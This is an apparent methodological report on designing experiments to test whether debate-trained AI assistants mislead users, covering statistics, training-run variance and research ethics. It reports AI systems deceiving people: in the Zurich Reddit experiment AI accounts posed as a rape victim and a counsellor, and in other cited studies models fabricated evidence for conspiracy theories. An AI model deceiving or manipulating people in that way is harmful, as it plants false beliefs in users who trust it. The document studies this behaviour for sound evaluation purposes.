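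People who answer "don't know" may still have a hunch, so researchers should also ask them for their best guess. *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test* reports a surgical trial with 26 patients in which including these guesses raised the index from 0.15 to 0.38 in one group and lowered it from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other. With so few patients, a handful of answers could cause changes this large.

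Above-chance guessing doesn't prove that the blinding failed. *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression* reports a trial in which 26 people on placebo correctly guessed their treatment, and 20 of them mentioned that they hadn't improved. Similarly, someone may guess that they had the debate-trained model because it changed their mind, which is the effect under study. If they guess because the model mentioned an "opponent", its style was recognisable, but the guess can't have influenced a rating they gave before hearing about debate training.

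The main analysis should keep people who guessed correctly or suspected persuasion. An assistant that sounds pushy may also make people suspicious in ordinary use, and excluding suspicious participants would hide that effect. Boissin and colleagues point out that analyses based on what people concluded after the chat can't be read as simple causal comparisons. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If those people were also harder to persuade, excluding them would have exaggerated the advantage of the human label.

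### If graders recognise the model

Graders should make their guesses after they finish grading, using a fresh sample of conversations. Correct guesses are more concerning from graders than from participants, because a grader's suspicion can directly change a score.

An extra panel of graders can show how much believing a model was trained to debate affects their grades. Half would see transcripts labelled "trained to win debates", and half would see the same transcripts labelled "standard assistant". Researchers would tell them the truth afterwards. If the panel finds manipulation in 12% of replies under the debate label and 8% under the other, the label alone adds 4 percentage points. A difference of that size between the models in the main grading could then be due entirely to graders' suspicion. That suspicion would not affect the main outcome, because a computer can score participants'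 ratings against the correct answers.

Having another model rewrite every transcript in one plain style before grading could remove what the graders are looking for. If the assistant wrote "This is without question the cheapest contract" and the rewriter changed this to "This contract is probably the cheapest", graders would not see the overconfidence. The rewriter might also drop a quotation or add a roaming charge that the assistant left out.

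Rewriting the replies before participants see them would be worse, because participants would no longer be talking to the model under study. The rewriting could especially distort the results if it removed evidence. In *Just the Facts*, conspiracy beliefs fell by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, compared with 10.9 points normally. Roughly halving the length of the AI's replies did not detectably reduce the effect.

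Graders can instead see only as much of the original as their task requires. To check facts and omissions, they can work from a list of the assistant's claims, which hides most of its style. Graders who judge confidence or emotional pressure need the original wording, but researchers can still mask explicit references to a debate, such as "my opponent".

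## How many people, topics and training runs are needed?

A study can test only a sample of the people who might use the assistant, the topics they might raise and the models that debate training could produce. Each sample adds uncertainty to conclusions about the training method. Extra participants and topics are fairly cheap, but extra training runs are not, so the number of runs usually limits what a study can detect.

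In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek. When accuracy didn't improve, they spent several weeks blaming the training data and built five new datasets. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and the models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap was larger than every difference between recipes that they had been trying to explain.

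### The statistical model

A regression can separate the effect of debate training from the other sources of variation. For person *i*, discussing topic *j* with the model from training run *k*:

*Y*ᵢⱼₖ = β₀ + β₁*X*ᵢⱼ + β₂*D*ₖ + *u*ⱼ + *w*ⱼ*D*ₖ + *r*ₖ + *e*ᵢⱼₖ

*Y* is the primary outcome, the person's rating after the chat, scored so that higher values are closer to the truth. *X* is their rating before the chat, and β₁ is how strongly *X* predicts *Y*. *D* is 1 for a debate-trained model and 0 for a matched control, so β₂ is the average effect of debate training. β₀ is the intercept.

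The terms *u*, *w* and *r* are random effects, which means that the regression treats the topics and runs as draws from a larger population. The term *u* accounts for some topics producing higher ratings with either model, and *w* is how far the effect of debate training on a topic is from its average across topics. The term *r* accounts for differences in how models from separate runs of the same recipe affect users, and *e* covers everything else about the person and the chat. If people discuss several questions each, the regression also needs a random effect for the person.

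*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* offers a close precedent for the analysis. Its model predicted people's final attitudes from their initial attitudes, the issue, the type of persuader and how many conversations they had already had, with random effects for each persuader and each person persuaded. Each training run is one sample of what debate training produces, roughly as each debater is one sample of debaters in general. The model used fixed effects for the ten issues, however, so strictly the results apply only to those ten. AI's advantage over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the issues, and some of that variation is due to chance.

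A study of debate training needs many more topics. Suppose the training's effect varies between topics with a standard deviation of 3 points, which is a guess. With 10 topics, this variation alone gives the estimated effect a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 3/√10 ≈ 0.95 points. With 100 topics, the standard error falls to 0.3 points.

### How many people

The number of people needed in each arm, ignoring variation between topics and runs for now, is

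*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/δ².

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's ratings and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ if it exists. With σ at 25 points and δ at 2, the study needs 15.7 × 625/4, or about 2,450 people per arm. Detecting a 1-point difference takes four times as many.

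Detecting a larger effect takes far fewer people. Smith and colleagues planned their test of manipulation warnings around a difference of 0.35 standard deviations, for which about 130 people per arm would have been enough. A 2-point difference is only 0.08 standard deviations when σ is 25. Debate training could well have an effect that small, because both groups talk to capable assistants.

Adjusting for the first rating multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two ratings. A requirement of 2,450 people falls to about 1,250 if the correlation is 0.7 and to about 1,840 if it is 0.5.

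Planners can easily count this saving twice, because a change score already uses the first rating. The standard deviations from the DISARM experiment, 25.0 and 22.6 points, are for changes in belief. If ratings before and after the chat are equally spread out, moving from change scores to the regression reduces the required sample only to (1 + ρ)/2 of its size, where ρ is the correlation between the two ratings. With ρ = 0.7, that is 85%, or about 2,090 people.

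Comparing the effects with and without an instruction to persuade (*T*₁ − *T*₀) takes more people. Detecting a 2-point difference between them takes about 4,900 people in each of the four groups before any adjustment.

### The floor set by training runs

These figures treat each arm as one fixed model. With *R* training runs per arm and a standard deviation of τ points between runs of the same recipe, the standard error of the difference between the arms is

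SE = √(2σ²/*n* + 2τ²/*R*).

Recruiting more people shrinks only the first term. If τ is 1 point, the standard error with three runs per arm is still √(2/3) ≈ 0.82 points, even with unlimited participants. Detecting a difference with 80% power requires it to be at least 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), or about 2.3 points. The 1-point value for τ is an assumption, since no published study appears to have measured how much debate-trained models from different runs vary in their effect on users.

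The true floor is higher because researchers don't know τ and have to estimate it from the runs, and three runs give only a very rough estimate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If scores follow a normal curve, three runs with that spread are compatible with a true value anywhere from about 2.3 to 28 points. Allowing for this uncertainty with the *t* distribution raises the floor from 2.3 points to about 3.1.

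The table gives the smallest difference detectable with 80% power when τ is 1. The last column assumes σ = 25 and a correlation of 0.7 with the first rating, and leaves out variation between topics.

| Runs per arm | Unlimited people, τ known | Unlimited people, τ estimated | 5,000 people per arm, τ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
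| 20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Ten training runs per arm, with 500 people per run, is a reasonable target for the main comparison. Spreading the same 5,000 people per arm over only three runs would nearly double the smallest detectable difference. The two arms would need 10,000 sessions in total. At 20 minutes each, these would cost £40,000 before fees if participants earned about £12 an hour, as they did in the study of expert persuaders. Training the 20 models could cost much more.

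Using a single training run per arm can be misleading. With 2,450 people per arm and τ at 1, an analysis that ignores variation between runs would find a "significant" difference about 38% of the time even if debate training had no effect on average. The difference between those two models would usually be real, and a developer deciding whether to release one of them should care about it, but it wouldn't be good evidence of debate training's effect.

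Many training experiments have only a few runs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) says comparisons across several seeds are rare because they are expensive. Kenton and colleagues had three runs of their single-model arm, four debate runs with different settings and one run rewarded using the answer key. They pooled the answers from all the runs in each arm and calculated a 99.87% probability that debate reached the higher peak accuracy. That calculation doesn't account for the small number of runs, although they did check that the debate runs varied about as much as the single-model runs.

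### Is one point a fair assumption?

The available evidence on variation between training runs is mostly about accuracy. In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), a small model trained with a common, efficient method had standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.6 points across three seeds on four tasks. Another method had a standard deviation of 7.4 points on a fifth task, with scores from 68.4% to 83.2%. The scores in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) give a standard deviation of about 0.1 points for one training method and 1.6 for another.

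Differences in accuracy between training runs cause smaller differences in users' beliefs. If a model moves people 10 points towards its answer whether or not the answer is right, replacing a wrong answer with a correct one moves them 20 points closer to the truth. A standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points in accuracy would then produce a standard deviation of 0.044 × 20 ≈ 0.9 points in users' average beliefs. Runs could also differ in how persuasively they argue, which would add to this variation. The expert study estimated a standard deviation of about 0.7 points in persuasive effect among human persuaders of the same class, though people are an imperfect analogy for training runs.

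So a spread of 1 point is plausible, but so is 2 points, which would double the floor. The spread may not follow a normal curve either. Kirouane and Petrocheilos thought their results looked more like an occasional failed run than ordinary noise.

*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* warns that runs branching from one partly trained model don't capture the variation of the full training procedure. This limit applies to a debate study because every arm deliberately starts from the same checkpoint. Even 20 runs would show only what debate training does to that starting model. Repeating the study with a second starting model would be a better use of money than a very large number of runs from the first.

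### Why "not significant" does not mean "no transfer"

A study with 500 people per arm and a standard deviation of 25 points would miss a real 2-point effect about three times in four, even if training runs didn't vary. Reporting a null result from such a study as "debate training does not make assistants misleading" would be wrong.

Smith and colleagues make a version of this mistake in an otherwise careful analysis when they conclude that their warnings reduced the change in beliefs without affecting people's confidence. The estimated difference in confidence was −0.78 points with a standard error of 1.75. The 95% interval therefore runs from about −4.2 to 2.7, so a fall of 4 points remains possible. Elasky and colleagues were more cautious and added a power calculation for the two pairs of models on which they found no benefit from debate.

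To argue that an effect is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin, which is the largest effect they would regard as unimportant, and then test two claims, that the true effect is below the negative margin and that it is above the positive one. If they can reject both at the 5% level, the effect is probably within the margin. Equivalently, they can check that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the negative and positive margins.

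For a margin of 0.1 standard deviations, the number needed per arm is

*n* = 2(1.645 + 1.28)²/0.1² ≈ 1,700.

The 1.645 is for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The 1.28 allows each test a 10% chance of failing, so that both succeed 80% of the time if debate training has no effect. If σ is 25, the margin is 2.5 points.

Variation between runs makes this number far too optimistic. With 1,700 people and three runs per arm, and τ still at 1, the 90% interval would typically extend about 2.5 points on either side of the estimate. It would fit inside the margin only if the runs happened to produce unusually similar results. If debate training has no effect, the design with ten runs and 5,000 people per arm has roughly a 90% chance of showing that any effect is within 2 points, again leaving out variation between topics.

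### Choosing the margin

A margin of 0.1 standard deviations is too wide to rule out effects that matter in large populations. The covert chatbot in Kalla's eight-week experiment had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, so it would count as harmless by this standard.

Akbulut and colleagues designed their experiments around low-level harm partly because it may add up across a society. Suppose people's ratings of a claim follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. If everyone moves 1 point away from the truth, about 1.6% of them cross the midpoint. If 10 million users ask an assistant about that claim, 160,000 of them cross to the wrong side. That might be tolerable for a claim about the best phone contract, but not for one about whether two medicines are safe together.

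Researchers should therefore base the margin, meaning the largest effect they would tolerate, on the harm that effect could cause. They can estimate how many users will raise a type of question, how much a 1-point shift changes what those users do and how much a wrong decision harms them. These estimates will be rough, but a margin chosen to suit the size of the study ignores harm altogether. If the tolerable effect is too small to test, researchers should say so and report the range of effects they can rule out.

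The margin should be set in points rather than standard deviations. A margin of 0.1 standard deviations is 2 points when the standard deviation is 20 points and 3 points when it is 30, so a noisier measure would make the test more lenient.

A developer who only wants to rule out harm can use a one-sided test. With the same margin of 0.1 standard deviations, this takes about 1,240 people per arm, before accounting for variation between training runs. The test would not show how much debate training helps users.

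### Preregistration and multiple comparisons

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. The plan should specify the regression, the margin, the numbers of people, topics and runs, and the rules for stopping recruitment and handling failed training runs. If researchers discard a run because it produced a strange model, they remove some of the variation they are trying to measure. They can replace a run that crashed, but should keep one that finished and turned out badly, unless a developer would reject such a model under a check that applies equally to every arm.

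A plan also makes it harder to redefine success afterwards. Kirouane and Petrocheilos set targets before a later round of reinforcement learning. After that round, the model obeyed an instruction to think in English 9.1 percentage points more often, which they reported as a real improvement that fell short of the target.

Preregistration doesn't guarantee an adequate sample. The study of expert persuaders was preregistered, but the researchers did no power calculation and recruited as many people as their time, budget and participant pool allowed. That was enough to detect differences of 4 points or more between AI and humans. Researchers who might report no effect need to justify their sample size beforehand.

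The plan should also commit to one primary outcome, users' ratings of factual claims, and one primary comparison, between the debate and single-model arms. A study that tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Researchers would be especially tempted to choose among outcomes here because, as Hackenburg and colleagues found with petitions, effects on attitudes and on actions can be almost uncorrelated.

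Secondary results need a correction for multiple tests. The simplest is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Smith and colleagues used it for ten ratings of their chatbot. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a result is not significant. Elasky and colleagues applied it within groups of related tests they had declared. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Hackenburg and colleagues used for eight persuasion strategies, limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results.

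Holm's method suits the comparisons between the other arms, where one false positive could lead a developer to change the training. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a long list of exploratory measures, such as individual manipulative cues. Two comparisons can be primary, but testing each at a 2.5% threshold requires about 21% more people.

### Dropout that differs between the arms

In the four experiments with expert persuaders, between 3.5% and 5.0% of people left before giving a final rating. Dropout differed between the groups in two of them. If a debate-trained assistant annoys sceptical users and they leave, the remaining users' ratings will overstate how persuasive it is.

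Lee bounds, which the expert study used, show how much this could matter. Suppose 97% of the debate-trained model's users finish, compared with 95% of the control's. Researchers remove the extra 2.1% (2/97) from the debate group, taking the people with the highest ratings in one calculation and those with the lowest in another. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, each removal shifts the group's average by about 1.3 points. An estimated effect of 2 points could therefore be from 0.7 to 3.3, before allowing for sampling error.

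The bounds assume that everyone who would finish the study with the control would also finish it with the debate-trained model. That may be false if the two assistants cause different kinds of users to quit.

For an effect as small as 2 points, preventing dropout is much better than correcting for it. The study can let people end the chat early and still pay them in full if they give the final rating. Researchers should also recruit about 5% more people than the calculation requires, and report how many left each arm and when.

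### Pilots with simulated users

Before paying participants, researchers can have a language model play the users. Thousands of simulated chats can reveal broken prompts, questions the assistants refuse to answer and topics on which they are almost never wrong. Analysts can also test their grading on these realistic transcripts.

Planners can't use simulated users to get the numbers for the power calculation. Simulated users don't behave quite like real participants, as Akbulut and colleagues' counts of manipulative cues suggest, and they may differ too little from one another. If the standard deviation of ratings were 12 points among simulated users but 25 among real people, planners would recruit about 570 people per arm when they needed 2,450.

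For planning, it is more useful for researchers to simulate thousands of datasets from the regression, each with a known effect and assumed variation between people, topics and runs, and count how often the analysis detects the effect. This shows how the whole design performs, including dropout and unequal group sizes. They should repeat the simulation with τ at 0.5, 1 and 2 points, because they know least about τ.

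A pilot with 300 real people can estimate the standard deviation of ratings to within about 2 points, along with the dropout rate and the correlation between the two ratings. Researchers shouldn't use it to estimate the effect of debate training, because with 150 people per arm the standard error would be nearly 3 points, larger than the effect they are looking for.

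## How far may researchers deceive participants?

Researchers can run this study without lying about its purpose. They have to hide the debate training until the last measurement, and the assistant has to get some answers wrong. But they can tell participants beforehand that they are withholding some information and that the assistant may make mistakes.

### Withholding, lying and false claims

Researchers can withhold the hypothesis without making participants believe anything false. For example, they can say that the study compares several versions of an assistant without mentioning the debate training. A false cover story, such as telling participants that they are trying out a new product, does make them believe something false. Exposing participants to false claims is a separate matter, because even someone who understands the study perfectly may leave it believing that a phone contract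 includes free roaming when it doesn't.

Costello and colleagues exposed participants to false claims without hiding that the claims came from an AI. Their consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and the model then made up evidence for conspiracy theories.

In a study of debate training, researchers choose questions that the starting model often gets wrong, so they know that some participants will hear false claims. They are responsible for correcting those claims, even though nobody tells the uninstructed assistant to say anything false. They bear more responsibility if they give both models an outdated price list or assign them wrong answers to defend.

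### What the rules allow

The *Belmont Report*, which a US national commission published in 1979, is the basis of American research ethics. Its first principle, respect for persons, means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, and protecting those less able to decide. The second, beneficence, means keeping harm low and benefits high, and the third, justice, means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. Under the report, researchers may withhold information from participants only if the research requires it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is a plan to debrief participants where appropriate.

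The commission also wanted researchers to answer direct questions about the research truthfully. Participants may ask the assistant such a question, for example "Were you trained to argue?" If a debate-trained model answers "no", the participant has been told a lie, which goes beyond withholding information. Both models' scripted reply to questions about themselves should therefore add that the researchers will explain the differences at the end.

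The Common Rule turns these principles into regulations for research that participating US federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate. Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), published by the US health department, a review board can approve a consent form that leaves out the study's purpose if:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk
- researchers couldn't practicably do it otherwise
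- they couldn't practicably use anonymous data, if they plan to use identifiable data
- the change won't harm participants' rights or welfare
- participants will get the missing information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

Minimal risk means that the likely harm is no greater than people face in daily life or routine examinations. Chat assistants already give people wrong answers every day, so researchers could argue that a few more add little risk. This argument is reasonable for questions about phone contracts but much weaker for questions about medicines, especially if the researchers have picked ones with a high error rate, because one mistake can do serious harm.

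Even a shortened consent form has to include "the information that a reasonable person would want to have" when deciding whether to take part. Some people would want to know that an assistant had been trained to win debates. Telling participants that the assistant's answers may be wrong or one-sided gives them the information that matters most to their decision.

Brief, harmless studies of adults can be exempt from most of the Common Rule if they meet one of three privacy conditions. If such a study deceives participants about its purpose, participants must agree beforehand to be unaware of that purpose or misled about it. A committee at MIT judged all four of Costello and colleagues' experiments exempt. Researchers studying debate training should probably ask for a full review anyway, because they expect some participants to leave the chat with false beliefs.

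The Common Rule doesn't automatically cover a company that pays for its own research. Under the rule, review boards should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's results among its risks. A board would therefore ignore the danger that someone uses the findings to build a more manipulative assistant, so the developer would have to consider that separately.

Psychologists have a stricter rule. Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) allows deception only if the study has significant prospective value and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as is feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and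 let people withdraw their data. A false cover story would be hard to justify under this standard in a study of debate training, because withholding the purpose should work about as well.

The association is revising the code. According to the American Psychological Association's *Ethics Committee Presents*, public comment on the revision ended in March 2025.

Other countries share many of these ideas but divide responsibility differently. According to a Lumen Learning textbook, Canada's national policy, the TCPS 2, and the American code both cover informed consent, deception and debriefing. Switzerland's Human Research Act covers research on diseases and the human body, so a university committee usually reviews experiments on persuasion instead. The Common Rule leaves foreign laws in force, so an online study that recruits in several countries has to follow the rules in each.

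### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of r/changemyview who didn't know they were in a study. On this Reddit forum, which has almost 4 million users, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind.

*Can AI Change Your View?*, the team's summary of its results, reports that semi-automated accounts commented on 1,061 posts. For about a third of the posts, chosen at random, the team first had another model guess the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. Depending on the method, 9% to 18% of the AI comments earned a delta, compared with 3% of comments by people.

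None of the posters had consented to the experiment. They had invited strangers to change their minds, but the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and reported that the AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers had withheld their purpose, let posters believe they were talking to a person and used invented experiences as evidence.

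The researchers had a serious scientific reason for working in secret. Participants in ordinary persuasion studies are paid and know they are being watched, so they may not react as they would elsewhere. People who run covert influence campaigns don't ask for consent either, and platforms need to know whether such campaigns work. The team also pointed out that a researcher had reviewed every comment for harmful content. Once the experiment was public, they apologised for breaking the forum's rules but maintained that the importance of the subject justified it.

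The moderators objected that people hadn't agreed to be experimented on. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion using a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum. OpenAI's method weakens the case that researchers had to deceive people to learn anything useful, although it can't show how a poster would react in a live discussion.

The deception also yielded weaker evidence than readers might infer from the headline figures. The team randomly assigned posts to three kinds of AI comment, but the human comments came from whoever chose to reply, so the comparison between AI and people wasn't randomised. The analysis also left out 583 of the 1,061 posts (55%) because they had since been deleted, though the people who wrote them may have read the AI's comments too.

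The team wrote in its summary that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The university gave a more qualified account, saying the committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and had given the team nonbinding advice to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. After the complaint, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before such experiments. It first defended publication because it considered the findings important and the risks small. The researchers then decided not to publish the paper.

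A developer that secretly gave the debate-trained model to some of its own customers would repeat the forum experiment's central mistake. The test would be cheap and very realistic, but customers who accept a product's terms of service haven't agreed to a test of whether the product misleads them. Researchers would also struggle to correct false beliefs in people who don't know they took part. A trial with volunteers, like Kalla's eight-week experiment, keeps much of the realism.

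### Invented charities and products

Akbulut and colleagues had their participants' consent but told them several false cover stories. Participants in the finance experiment thought they were beta-testing an AI investment platform, and those in the health experiment thought they were beta-testing an AI health platform. In the policy experiment, participants thought local non-profit organisations were partners in the study. The researchers had invented the non-profits, the investment funds, the food supplements and the focus groups whose reviews appeared on the health cards. Participants in the finance experiment also staked a bonus on their investment strategy, but the promised replay of historical markets never took place.

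Google DeepMind's internal review board, chaired by independent academics, supervised the study. At the end, every participant went through a debriefing with a video, written explanations and a compulsory quiz.

Inventing the products gave participants some protection, since nobody can buy a supplement that doesn't exist. But someone the AI persuaded to prefer a fictional high-risk technology fund might become more willing to put savings into a real one. The policies, which included facial recognition by the police and a national minimum wage in India, were real, so revealing that the non-profits were fictional wouldn't undo a change of opinion about a policy.

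A compulsory quiz can show that people understood the explanation, but not that their beliefs returned to what they were. The final belief ratings can't show this either, because participants gave them before the debriefing.

Researchers studying debate training can get most of the same protection without deception by telling participants that the customer and the phone contracts are fictional. Participants may care less about a made-up customer than about themselves, but the bonus for choosing the best contract gives them a reason to get the answer right.

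### Can debriefing undo the damage?

Costello and colleagues checked what people believed after the correction. Participants whom the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory first read that it might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which was given the full conversation and the persuader's instructions and told to rebut each false claim.

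On average, the correction more than reversed the persuasive chat's effect on belief in the theory. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction and ended 5.8 points below its level before the chat. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below.

That is encouraging, but participants gave the last rating in the same session. Some may have reported less belief because they had just learned that the AI had lied and they knew which answer the researchers would prefer. Others may have stayed convinced even though the average fell. Nobody checked whether the belief returned a week or a month later.

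In the first experiment, the persuasive chats also raised belief in conspiracy theories that the AI hadn't discussed, and increased trust in AI by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured these side effects before the correction. Afterward, they asked again only about the theory under discussion, so the side effects may have lasted.

A debriefing has to give the right answer and any important facts the assistant left out, because rebutting false claims is also not enough when the assistant has misled someone with true ones. If it only left out the roaming charges, for example, there is no false claim to rebut.

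The debriefing also has to leave correct beliefs intact. If the assistant is right on 70% of the questions, a general warning that it "may have misled you" could make people doubt many correct answers. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues also gave the corrective chat to people whom the AI had argued out of a conspiracy theory, and they kept their more accurate beliefs. Correcting specific claims is therefore safer than casting doubt on the whole conversation.

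Researchers can rely on debriefing to correct false claims that would do little harm if a few people went on believing them, but not claims that could injure someone who missed or forgot the correction. In a study with 10,000 sessions and a dropout rate of 4%, 400 sessions would end early, some of them after the participant had heard a false claim but before the debriefing.

### A protocol for this study

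The consent form could read:

"You will ask an AI assistant some questions. Some of what it tells you may be wrong or one-sided, so please don't act on it. We can't explain the full purpose of the study until it ends, but we will give you the correct answers to the factual questions at the end of each session. You can stop at any time and still be paid. Once we have explained everything, you can have your data deleted."

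Factual questions should be about fictional products or obscure subjects on which a mistake would do little harm. Questions about contested opinions should avoid upcoming elections and topics that invite the assistant to malign a group. Researchers should also keep false claims from spreading beyond the study, which is why Costello and colleagues had people write mock social media posts. If participants can donate to a real charity, they should be able to change their decision after the debriefing.

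Children shouldn't take part, and neither should adults who are in crisis or can't give informed consent. HHS also lists economically or educationally disadvantaged people among those who may be vulnerable to undue influence. Excluding all disadvantaged people would be a mistake, because an assistant may mislead some of them more than other people, and researchers would learn little about how it affects them. Researchers can protect them better by choosing harmless topics and guaranteeing a basic payment.

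A chat should end immediately if the participant becomes distressed or the assistant gives dangerous advice, and a staff member should then contact the participant. Both models need the same safety filter, and researchers should report how often it intervened for each, since a difference between the models would itself be a result.

The study as a whole also needs a stopping rule. For example, an independent monitor could check the first 200 people who received a wrong answer, and pause the study if their average belief in it after the correction is still more than 3 points higher than before the chat. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average has a standard error of 25/√200 ≈ 1.8 points. The study would then pause by chance about 5% of the time if the correction worked completely, and about 87% of the time if 5 points of false belief remained.

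The monitor shouldn't stop the study merely because one model looks more persuasive. Stopping when the gap happens to be large would exaggerate the effect of debate training.

Participants should get the right answers, with sources, straight after their last rating in each session. Anyone who leaves early should get them by message the same day. Researchers therefore can't measure how long a false belief would have lasted without correction. They can still keep the debate training secret until the one-month follow-up, since knowing the right answers doesn't reveal it.

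At that follow-up, participants should rate the corrected claims again. Researchers can compare these ratings with those of the group that chatted about something unrelated. If the false beliefs have returned, researchers should give a second correction to everyone who heard those claims.

Participants can make an informed decision about whether to withdraw their data only after they learn about the debate training. Researchers therefore have to keep the code that links each person to their answers until perhaps two weeks after the full explanation. People who were badly misled may be embarrassed and more likely to withdraw, which would make the assistant look safer than it is. Researchers should report how many people withdrew from each group and apply the same bounds as for dropout.

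### The cost in realism

A warning on the consent form may make people more careful than they would be at home. In Orchinik and Rand's study, a warning about persuasion roughly halved its effect. A plain statement that information may be inaccurate is milder, and Costello and colleagues' participants still changed their beliefs substantially after reading one. But every participant read it, so nobody knows how much more their beliefs would have changed without it. If a warning halved the difference between the two models, the study would need four times as many people to detect it.

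The bigger limitation is that researchers can't directly test how an assistant harms people's beliefs about their own health or money. For example, it would be unethical to let an assistant mislead someone about their own medicine and then wait to see whether they take the wrong dose.

Researchers can estimate the risk indirectly. Experts could grade both models' answers to real health questions without showing them to participants. Suppose 6% of the debate-trained model's answers and 5% of the control's are wrong, and that users in the low-stakes experiment accepted 60% of the debate-trained model's wrong answers and 45% of the control's. If users accepted wrong health answers at the same rates, they would accept a wrong answer on 6% × 60% = 3.6% of health questions with the debate-trained model and 5% × 45% ≈ 2.3% with the control.

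Results from other subjects may not apply to medical advice. People may check it more carefully because more is at stake, or less carefully because they feel unable to judge it. Akbulut and colleagues found that results in one subject didn't reliably predict results in another.

A trial with real health questions might be acceptable if experts had no reason to think that either model gave worse advice, and if volunteers knew they were comparing two versions. But if a low-stakes study showed that debate training makes an assistant more misleading, experts would have such a reason, and it would be wrong to run the trial, even though that is the result that most needs confirming in medicine.
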